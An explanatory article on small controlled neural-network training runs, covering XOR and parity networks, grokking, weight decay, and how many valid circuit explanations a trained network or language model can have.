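# Small controlled training runs: what simple tasks reveal about learned algorithms and how networks acquire them

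## What small controlled training runs are and why researchers use them

In a small controlled training run, a researcher trains a very small neural network on a task whose correct rule they already know, and changes one part of the set-up at a time. The usual tasks come from logic and school arithmetic. In XOR, the answer is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Parity extends this to a string of bits, and the answer is 1 when the string contains an odd number of 1s. Modular addition gives the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number, as when adding hours on a clock. Many of these runs take seconds or minutes.

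Researchers use these runs to study the learned algorithm, which is the procedure that a trained network's weights carry out. Two networks can give the same answer to every input and still reach it by different steps. Many of these researchers work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Others study why training leads to one procedure rather than another, and how long that takes.

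### A network small enough to write out

In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained networks on strings of thirty random bits. The correct answer is 1 if the first three bits contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The other twenty-seven bits don't affect the answer.

Their network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the most basic kind of neural network. Numbers enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers, and leave through a final layer called the readout. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training changes only the weights and biases, which together are called the network's parameters.

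Three hidden neurons are enough for this task, and one can set their weights by hand. Let s be the number of 1s among the first three bits. Each hidden neuron gets a weight of 1 from each of those three bits and a weight of 0 from the other twenty-seven, and the three biases are 0, −1 and −2. With readout weights of 1, −2 and 2, the output is

s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

which comes to 0, 1, 0, 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. Counting any output above one half as the answer 1, this network is correct on every possible string. Without the ReLU the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum of the bits, and no such sum goes up, down and up again as the 1s accumulate.

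Transformers, the networks behind large language models, work on sequences of symbols called tokens. For example, "7 + 5 =" contains four tokens. A table turns each token into a list of numbers. An attention layer then lets each position collect information from earlier positions, in proportions that depend on the content of both, and an MLP processes the result at each position. The readout gives every possible next token a score. A one-layer transformer goes through attention and the MLP only once. Researchers often use it for experiments on arithmetic because the last position has to gather the two numbers in a single step, and the network can compute the sum in only a few places.

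### How training sets the weights

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, this is nearly always cross-entropy. The network's scores are converted to probabilities, and the loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. A coin-flip guess on the thirty-bit task has a loss of 0.69. The loss is 0.01 if the network gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The loss can improve for a long time while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability.

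Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly adjusting the network's weights. For each weight, it computes the slope of the loss, which is how the loss would change if the weight grew slightly, then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates these slopes from a small random batch of examples at each update. Adam, a later refinement, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its recent slopes have been, so weights with small slopes move too.

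Most runs also use weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every update. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that a common shortcut, adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, amounts to weight decay under plain SGD but not under Adam, which rescales the penalty along with everything else. Their remedy, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately. The update, as the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives it, is

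new w = w − αλw − α·m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, λ the weight decay, m and v running averages of the slope and of its square, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW has become the default in many software frameworks, though newer optimisers such as Muon now compete with it. The textbook puts the usual λ at 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that the loss leaves alone would then take about 69,000 updates to halve. At λ = 1, a value common in experiments on small arithmetic tasks, it takes about 700.

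Pearce and colleagues trained on a fixed sample of 1,200 of the little over a billion possible thirty-bit strings and tested on others. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs kept out of training. It can differ greatly from accuracy on the sample, because a network with enough weights can use the distracting bits to identify each training string, score 100% on the sample and do no better than chance elsewhere. The alternative is to draw fresh examples at every step. Strings then hardly ever repeat, so memorising them doesn't help, and the training loss itself measures performance on new data. With a fixed sample, researchers can also vary the number of different training examples, called the sample budget.

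A run also needs a stopping rule. Early stopping ends training once a chosen measure, usually held-out loss, stops improving, while a loss cutoff ends it at a preset training loss. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so they can return to them later. The starting weights and the choice of training strings are random, and a seed, a single number given to the random number generator, determines both. The training configuration is the full set of these choices, including the optimiser, learning rate, network size and seed.

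### Looking inside

A circuit is a part of a network that is enough to produce a given behaviour. In the hand-built network, it consists of three input bits, three hidden neurons and the connections from them to the readout. A trained network may also keep some weight on the other twenty-seven bits, in which case researchers have to show that cutting those connections doesn't change the network's answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measure this by circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

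Ablation means switching off part of a network, often by setting its output to zero, to see what changes. Ablating the third hidden neuron of the hand-built network changes the output only when all three bits are 1. The output then falls from 1 to −1, which makes the answer wrong, so the neuron evidently handles that case.

Other interventions overwrite an internal value instead of deleting it. Suppose a researcher believes that the network computes whether there is at least one 1, at least two and at least three, counts each "yes" as 1, and then takes the first result minus the second plus the third. The second neuron outputs 0 on the bits 1, 0, 0 and 1 on the bits 1, 1, 0. The researcher runs the network on 1, 0, 0 but replaces the second neuron's output with its value from 1, 1, 0. The network's output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, so its answer is 0. Making the same swap in the proposed algorithm,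 so that "at least two" counts as true, gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the two answers agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. It is a stricter test than comparing answers on ordinary inputs, because it also checks the intermediate steps.

### From XOR to arithmetic tables

The main elements of small controlled training runs were in place by 1986, and some of the tasks are older. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simple networks of the day could not compute parity unless at least one of their detectors took in every input. XOR is the two-bit case, and no network without a hidden layer can compute it. Hidden layers remove the obstacle, but no rule for training them was as dependable as the one for networks without them. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*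 (1985), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams proposed backpropagation, which computes how the error changes with each weight in one backward pass through the network. They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and only two runs failed, both stuck at the same poor solution. Their student Yves Chauvin varied the number of hidden neurons and then the learning rate. Learning took about 245 presentations of the patterns with two hidden neurons and about 120 with thirty-two. The three researchers also read the weights of a network trained on four-bit parity and found that its hidden neurons counted bits, much as the hand-built network does. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), they trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, and it answered the four held-out facts correctly. They also used weight decay, shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each update,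 to make the result easier to interpret.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) revived small controlled training runs in *Grokking*. In the preceding decade, researchers had mostly used copying, sorting and multi-digit arithmetic as benchmarks, with unlimited training data. Power and colleagues limited the data by writing out complete tables of a binary operation, such as division modulo 97, then training on a random share of the entries and holding out the rest. Every number appeared as an abstract symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had to infer everything about a symbol from the equations in which it occurred, rather like filling in a Sudoku.

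A two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters was trained on half of the division table's 9,312 entries and fitted them almost perfectly in under 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on the held-out entries barely rose until about 100,000 updates, and took close to a million to reach the same level. Held-out loss got worse from roughly update 100 to update 100,000, then began to improve. Ordinary early stopping would have ended the run near the beginning and left a network that had only memorised the training entries.

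The length of the delay depended on how much of the table was used for training. Power and colleagues tested this with the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where the "product" of two reorderings is the result of doing one after the other. Around a training share of 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point of the table raised the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a factor of five to eight over five points. The time needed to fit the training entries hardly changed, and if anything fell. With a large training share, the two accuracies rose more or less together, so the long delay occurred only when the data were barely sufficient.

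Of all the changes Power and colleagues tried, weight decay most reduced the amount of data the network needed. On the same table, with a budget of 100,000 updates, it more than halved the requirement compared with most other changes to the training configuration. Shrinking weights towards their starting values instead of zero also helped, though less. Noise in the updates was useful too, and the learning rate had to fall within a range of about one order of magnitude. Late generalisation can also occur without weight decay. The million-update division run used plain Adam with no weight decay, a setup they chose to show how late generalisation can come.

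When Power and colleagues gave some training entries wrong answers, the network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set at about the same speed, and up to 1,000 wrong entries did little harm to held-out accuracy. The network therefore had enough capacity to memorise the training set, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why it learned the rule. For some tables, it never learned the rule. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, for example, it only memorised the training entries, even when trained on 95% of the table. These experiments have been influential, but they used only three seeds for most settings and seven for the timing curves.

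### What counts as grokking

Power and colleagues called the phenomenon grokking, which here means a rise in held-out accuracy long after the network has fitted its training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, cautions against using the term for every late improvement in held-out performance, since the long delay is the defining feature. The book also recommends reporting continuous quantities such as cross-entropy alongside accuracy, because a measure with a threshold can make gradual change look like a jump.

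The thirty-bit task shows how a gradual change can look sudden. Pearce and colleagues' network first memorised its 1,200 strings, with large weights on all thirty bits. Weight decay then shrank the weights on the distracting bits. (They penalised the sum of absolute weights, because the more usual penalty on squared weights left redundant neurons.) Most weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one, but held-out loss dropped sharply only when the last connections to the distracting bits disappeared. Training loss rose slightly before that drop, because the smaller weights fit the training data less closely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found similarly gradual change in transformers that had learned to add by rotating around a circle. They tracked it with progress measures, which are quantities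 computed from weights or activations that change steadily while loss or accuracy appears stuck.

Grokking depends on the training configuration at least as much as on the task. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the thirty-bit task, nine for each setting. With too little weight decay, the networks kept memorising the training data. With more, they generalised late, and with more still, training and held-out loss fell together. Beyond that, the networks learned nothing. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables.

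### What simple tasks allow, and what they cost

Algorithmic tasks are popular partly because researchers can check a proposed circuit against a known algorithm, according to *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026). In that study, the trained network's solution also suggested two mathematical results, which the researchers then proved without the network. Experimenters can also control the difficulty of the examples, which isn't known in advance for ordinary text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) used arithmetic expressions modulo 23 and varied the mix of short and long ones while keeping the network and optimiser fixed, so any change in the loss curve had to come from the mix.

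Small tables also permit exact measurement. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers on addition tables with 100 cells, tested every cell, and computed the best held-out accuracy that any method could reach. This ceiling falls when training omits a whole row of the table, meaning every equation that starts with a certain symbol, because a network then can't learn from the data how that symbol behaves in first position. Leaving out one, two or three rows put the ceiling at 71%, 43% and 14% of the 30 test cells. None of 144 runs exceeded its ceiling by more than chance allows. When a network fails to generalise, researchers can therefore tell whether the data lacked the necessary information or the network failed to use it.

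Researchers can sometimes list every candidate explanation of how a small network works. Méloux and colleagues trained MLPs with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR. The six hidden neurons have only 64 subsets, so a computer can test each subset as the possible location of an intermediate step. It can also test every subnetwork. In a large model, researchers have to search with shortcuts and cannot know which explanations they have missed.

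Chance also affects whether a training run succeeds. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters, and a representative run took 67 seconds on an ordinary processor. Changing the number of processor threads alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding, yet it flipped 49 out of 300 seeds between success and failure. The overall success rate did not detectably change. Three striking conclusions that Ootani had drawn from single runs did not hold up with repeated runs. One was that the task (a·b + c·d) modulo 10 was too hard for the network. The network failed in all ten seeds when trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, but succeeded in all five when trained on 40%. Even with ten seeds, a success rate is uncertain by 15 to 30 percentage points. Ootani counted any run that reached 70% held-out accuracy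 as a success, and the delay after fitting the training data was short, so these rates measure generalisation rather than grokking in the strict sense.

Repetition does not solve every problem, as Ootani's results on weight decay show. In the first study, increasing weight decay raised the success rate from 20% to 90%, but increasing it past a certain point reduced the rate to zero. That network had previously trained on ordinary text. When Ootani repeated the comparison with networks of the same size trained from scratch, the collapse did not appear within the range tested, and he concluded that it was a property of the earlier set-up.

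The drawback of so much control is that the experimenter picks the task, which may resemble nothing that a large model does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that hand-crafted tasks in general involve no natural language, which leaves it unclear how the findings transfer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, raises the same concern. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, value simplified settings and note that every weight and gradient in a training run can be measured. Yet they expect a good theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, and would accept those failures if the theory got the larger cases right.

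Ootani tested part of the objection by enlarging the network from 12,000 to 50 million parameters and training it on the same tables. The accuracy ceilings stayed the same. The larger networks also still generalised later when the two numbers in a sum used different codes for the digits, and in this case they did worse than the small networks. But the tables still had only 100 cells, and Ootani does not claim that the larger networks reached their answers by the same mechanism as the small ones.

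## Logic gates: many explanations for one trained network

Researchers usually explain a network by identifying one algorithm and the neurons that carry it out. Networks trained on logic gates such as XOR are small enough for researchers to test every candidate explanation and see whether only one fits.

### Two formulas for XOR

Two hidden neurons are enough to compute the XOR of two bits, A and B:

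ReLU(A + B) − 2·ReLU(A + B − 1)

| A | B | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron is positive if at least one bit is 1, so it computes A OR B. The second is positive only if both bits are 1, so it computes A AND B. The whole network therefore computes (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B).

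XOR can also be written as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A), and the network ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A) follows this formula. Its first neuron is positive only on the input 1, 0 and its second only on 0, 1. The two networks give identical answers, but their hidden neurons show which formula each one uses. In the first network, each hidden neuron has the same value on 1, 0 as on 0, 1, so no part of it could represent "A and not B".

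Trained networks usually have more neurons than they need, so it is less clear that only one explanation fits. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability rule out all but one. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values fits the data. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated standard. Two explanations conflict if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. The weights stay fixed, so this question is separate from whether networks trained from different seeds learn different algorithms.

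### Two ways to search for an explanation

Some researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards, a strategy Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". The researcher accepts a circuit if its circuit error is zero, then assigns a logic gate to each neuron, using a cutoff to turn the neuron's output into "true" or "false".

This assignment, or mapping, has to be consistent. Applying the proposed gate to the values read from one layer must give the same result as reading the next neuron after the network computes it. On the input 0, 1, the hidden neurons of the first XOR network output 1 and 0, which read as "OR is true, AND is false". The gate "first and not second" turns this into "true", and the network's output, 1, also reads as "true". The mapping is also consistent on the other three inputs.

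Requiring consistency can still leave more than one explanation. A OR B can't be false while A AND B is true, so the four inputs produce only three of the four possible combinations of these two values. The final gate could therefore be "first and not second" or "exactly one of the two", since these gates differ only on the missing combination. The first neuron's gate also depends on the cutoff. Its output is 0, 1 or 2, so a cutoff of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cutoff of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The AND reading fails in this network because both neurons would then be "false" on 0, 0 and on 0, 1, which have different answers. In a larger network, another neuron may distinguish these two inputs.

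The opposite strategy, "what-then-where", is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. Interchange intervention accuracy measures the match as the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Each swap uses an ordered pair of inputs, one to run on and one to supply the new value. Two bits give four inputs and therefore 16 pairs. In the hand-built network, the OR step and the AND step each score 16 out of 16 if the final gate is "first and not second", but 15 if it is "exactly one of the two". The second gate fails when the network runs on 0, 0 with the second neuron's value taken from 1, 1. The network's output becomes 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as "false", while "exactly one of the two" gives "true". This swap makes OR false and AND true, which no ordinary input does, and so it rules out a gate that had passed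 the consistency test.

Méloux and colleagues made each search as complete as they could. For circuits, they ran every subnetwork on its own. To interpret a circuit, they worked forward one layer at a time, tried every way of separating a neuron's outputs into two groups, and followed each workable gate as a separate branch. They ignored interpretations that only swapped the labels 0 and 1. They also left out gates spread over several neurons, so this search undercounts the possible interpretations. For the opposite strategy, they listed all 56 formulas up to three levels deep that use AND, OR and NOT and are equivalent to XOR. They then tried every subset of neurons as the location of each intermediate step.

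### Tens of thousands of explanations

A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite strategy on this network, using only two formulas. They found 159 perfect mappings, counting only those not contained in a larger one, with at least one for each formula.

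They described a second network of the same size in more detail. It had 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 readings in total. One of these circuits, with four hidden neurons, had 24 readings. A single first-layer neuron in that circuit can be read as "not both" with a cutoff just below zero, or as "neither" with a cutoff of 0.32. Each choice leads to a full explanation of the network. Four of the 56 formulas fitted perfectly, in twelve placements.

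Some of these explanations are duplicates in all but name. Two of the four formulas are

NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

These describe the same computation by De Morgan's laws, which relate AND to OR through NOT. They also match the same neurons, with "true" and "false" swapped. The other two formulas are a similar pair that compute XOR and then combine the result with A OR B, which doesn't change it. Removing the duplicates leaves six of the twelve placements. The exact totals therefore depend on what counts as a different explanation, but even the reduced list has two algorithms, each with several locations.

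Méloux and colleagues found many more explanations when they widened both hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. The true numbers for the wider networks are higher, because a full search was too large and they checked only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

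### What the training configuration changes

Training stopped at a mean squared error of 0.001 per gate, so the networks computed their gates only approximately. To test whether more training would remove the surplus explanations, Méloux and colleagues varied the loss cutoff from 0.1 to 0.000001. At 0.00001 and below, the number of formulas that fitted fell modestly but significantly, while the number of placements per formula did not change. Networks stopped at 0.1 had significantly fewer perfect circuits and fewer readings of each than networks trained to the lower cutoffs, which all gave about the same numbers.

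Adding random noise to the training inputs had a larger effect, though it didn't help. The average number of perfect circuits fell from 52 to 29, but the number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, and the total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000. The numbers of fitting formulas and their placements hardly changed.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained 100 networks with some of the four inputs appearing more often than others. The entropy of the inputs ranged from 0.8 bits to 2 bits, where all four are equally common. Uneven training produced significantly more circuits and more readings in total, but fewer readings per circuit. Again, the formulas showed no significant change. The straight line fitted to the circuit counts predicts fewer than zero circuits for perfectly even inputs, so it indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than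 its size.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations the most. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of fixed width to compute up to six different gates on the same two input bits, with one output per gate. They expected this to make the networks use their neurons more fully. Under both strategies, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off.

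None of these changes reduced the number of explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate, so training is not the only source of the problem. A network can evidently have several valid explanations just because it has more parts than the gate requires.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what a network will do and shows how to change it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Researchers could also judge an explanation by other practical standards, such as how well it lets them estimate a network's accuracy.

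This reply is hard to fault for XOR. The tests cover every input and every swap, so rival explanations that pass them all are equally useful for those purposes. In a large model, researchers can test only a sample of inputs and swaps. Two explanations that agree on the sample may disagree on an untested input, so it matters which one a researcher chooses.

Preferring the smallest circuit is an obvious tie-breaker, but "smallest" can be defined in several ways. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows this with a toy network whose output is the XOR of six internal parts. One part holds B, two hold A, two hold A XOR B, and the last is always 0. Everything except B cancels out, so the network outputs B.

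The part that holds B is a perfect circuit on its own. B and both copies of A also form a perfect circuit. Removing any one of these three parts breaks it, but removing both copies of A at once does not. A method that tests one removal at a time would therefore stop at the three-part circuit. A stricter definition requires that no group of parts be removable. Five circuits satisfy it: B alone, and the four ways of pairing a copy of A with a copy of A XOR B. The only way to single out B is to choose the circuit with the fewest parts, and in other networks there could be a tie. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

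A stricter test of the circuit itself can rule out more candidates. Hadad and colleagues required circuits in image classifiers to stay close to the full network over a continuous range of inputs, and checked this with software that proves properties of neural networks. Of the circuits chosen by the usual method of checking sample inputs, only 19% met the requirement for handwritten digits and 47% for a set of small colour photographs. Circuits found with the proof software all met it and were only slightly larger. For the digits, finding each circuit this way took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second. Many different circuits could still pass the same proof.

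Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a related weakness, which is that the circuit a method finds can change when a few examples change. They run the method on many random subsets of the examples and keep a component only if it appears in a large enough share of the runs. A theorem then guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the decision would survive a certain number of added, removed or replaced examples:

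r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the required share and p is the probability of dropping each example. If both are 0.9, the guarantee covers four changes. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than the originals, with equal or better accuracy. Certification makes a circuit reproducible, but a method can reliably return the same circuit and still miss others that work just as well.

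Méloux and colleagues see more promise in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Interchange intervention accuracy is based on only part of this theory. The full version requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. Many of the XOR explanations ignore neurons that are active in the full network, so they would have to meet a much harder standard. Méloux and colleagues did not test how many would meet that standard.

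Another response is to avoid the search by building a network from a known formula. In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) propose a training method that learns a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates and then translates it into a ReLU network. The method starts with an incomplete table of inputs and correct answers and estimates each input bit's influence, the probability that flipping the bit changes the answer. It selects a few of the most influential bits and uses Espresso, an established program for simplifying logic formulas, to find a short formula for them. It then finds a formula for the remaining errors and combines the two with XOR. After several rounds, it replaces each gate with a small ReLU network that computes it exactly.

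The result comes with a certificate listing which group of neurons computes which gate. Individual neurons don't need to have a meaning of their own. Under certain conditions, including that the errors left at each round depend on only a few bits, the method has an error bound that scales roughly as √(mB/T), where m is the number of rounds, B the number of bits and T the number of examples.

On random logic functions that depend on only some of the bits, these networks were more accurate than Adam-trained networks of the same size in several settings with little data, and less accurate in others. The method estimates influence from pairs of examples that differ in a single bit, and such pairs can be rare. A random sample of 1,200 thirty-bit strings, the size that Pearce and colleagues used for their parity task, has only about a 2% chance of containing even one.

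The certificate records how the network was built, which searching cannot establish for a network trained in the ordinary way. The finished network can still have other consistent explanations. The certificate also can't help with models that already exist, including today's language models.

### Beyond toy networks

Méloux and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether the problem is limited to toy examples. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. The network had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons. They separated the three small layers from the rest and searched them for circuits, using the values that the large layers produced from real images as inputs. They found 3,209 circuits that worked. Each becomes a circuit of the whole network when attached to the complete large layers, so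 the whole network has at least that many. But these circuits differ only in the last few neurons, where the network is as small as the XOR networks. The experiment shows that realistic data do not remove the problem, but it provides little evidence about the effect of size.

In 2026, several groups looked for alternative circuits in language models, most of them by comparing circuits that a search program had found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a program to find a circuit in GPT-2 and then another that overlapped with it as little as possible. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. A circuit counted as correct if it gave Mary a higher probability than John.

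The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each gave the right answer every time, even with the model's other connections switched off. As Chen and colleagues collected 20 such circuits, the number of connections common to all of them kept falling. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and the program could still find good circuits after they excluded any one of the three.

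When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, the model was right just 46% of the time, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to both circuits, or some of the other remaining connections interfere with the second one. In either case, the second circuit could not take over if the first were removed.

The search method also affects which circuit is found. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two popular methods to six tasks in five language models, treating each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer) and each MLP as a single component. For the same task, the two methods found circuits with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. For two different tasks, one of the methods found circuits with an overlap of 0.56. With that method, removing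 a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Two circuits for one task may therefore differ because they were found with different methods, and neither is necessarily specific to the task.

Researchers disagree on whether such alternatives are truly different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that they are not. They had models continue a sequence of random words that had appeared earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the words were. They then extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

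The circuits often had different connections but were largely interchangeable. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches that used equally common words, yet a circuit from one search was about as accurate on the examples from another. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five word-frequency conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped internal values between prompts with rare and common words, the output of those four models followed the swapped-in value at least 94% of the time.

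They then checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy a symbol from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these networks, switching off components had already shown that the two rules relied on different parts. The tests detected the difference in all six, which makes their negative result for the Pythia models more convincing.

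*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for different versions of the same task. Circuits found for one version often worked poorly on another and shared few connections with that version's circuits, which the paper interprets as evidence of different mechanisms. Both findings could be right, because replacing common words with rare ones leaves the steps of a copying task unchanged, while a new version of a task may require different steps.

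Mahale (2026) disputes the single-mechanism view more directly in *Explanation Multiplicity*. He kept GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task fixed and varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to switch off a connection and how to score the result. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common description placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

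Mahale then compared which examples the circuits got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of the examples on average, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. He concludes that the circuits are not different descriptions of the same mechanism.

The low kappa is weaker evidence than it appears. A third of the circuits had ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. Circuits that do little better than guessing will agree only by chance, whatever the full model does. Kappa stayed below 0.05 for the accurate circuits too, but this shows only that their few errors fell on different examples.

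Bayat Makou and colleagues report a much higher figure, with their circuits agreeing on 78 to 93% of examples, but they did not correct it for chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Bayat Makou and colleagues' argument relies on exchanging circuits and internal values, and Mahale's study has no comparable test. For now, the single-mechanism view has better support on the copying task, and the question remains open for the Mary-and-John task.

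Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, came closest to the exhaustive method used for XOR. He asked three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two-step questions, such as who killed the father of *The Lion King*'s main character. The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar. For each question, he selected twelve neurons and overwrote their values with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This usually made Simba a more likely answer than Scar. Overwriting twelve random neurons never had this effect.

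Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed it, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test. If it holds, part of the apparent redundancy exists because many small changes can tip a model that is already close to changing its answer.

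## Sparse parity with fresh examples: progress the loss does not show

Méloux and colleagues searched XOR networks that had already finished training. With sparse parity, which generalizes XOR, researchers can follow a network while it finds its algorithm. The label is the parity of k bits in a string of n, and the network has to discover which k bits matter. Pearce and colleagues' thirty-bit task is a sparse parity task with k = 3 and a fixed sample of strings. The runs in this section instead use new random strings at every update.

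### No credit for a partial guess

The arithmetic is simpler if each bit is written as +1 instead of 0 and −1 instead of 1. The parity of a set of bits is then their product, which is −1 when the set contains an odd number of −1s.

Suppose the hidden set is bits 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses bits 1 and 2. The guess matches the label only when bit 3 is +1, which is half the time. Every other wrong set also gives 50% accuracy, so accuracy does not show how close a wrong guess is. This is because when the parities of two different sets are multiplied together, the shared bits cancel, and the product of the remaining bits is +1 as often as −1.

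A few examples contain enough information to identify the set. Fifty bits have 19,600 subsets of three, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones that remain. After 20 examples, an average of 0.02 wrong subsets are left. In general, the number of examples needed grows only as k log n, but checking every subset takes on the order of n^k steps.

*From Approximation to Emergence* explains a shortcut that works when every label is correct. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such equations, quickly finds the hidden set. The shortcut fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong, and some cryptographic schemes rely on the belief that no fast method exists for that case.

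Gradient descent works with averages over examples rather than solving equations. A classic result shows that any algorithm that receives only averages, with a fixed amount of error, needs on the order of n^k of them to learn a sparse parity.

### Which networks learned it

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that many small networks learn sparse parity in a number of updates not far above this limit. They trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with a zigzag or sine-wave response, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. The strings had 10, 20 or 30 bits, with two, three or four hidden bits. They also varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024, the loss, and the distribution of the starting weights.

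A run succeeded if the network classified all 8,192 test strings correctly within 100,000 updates. Barak and colleagues counted a configuration as a success if at least 5 of 25 runs succeeded at the best of four learning rates, and every configuration met this lenient criterion. With large enough batches, nearly all runs converged. MLPs with only k hidden neurons and transformers were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16. The transformers also needed Adam instead of plain SGD.

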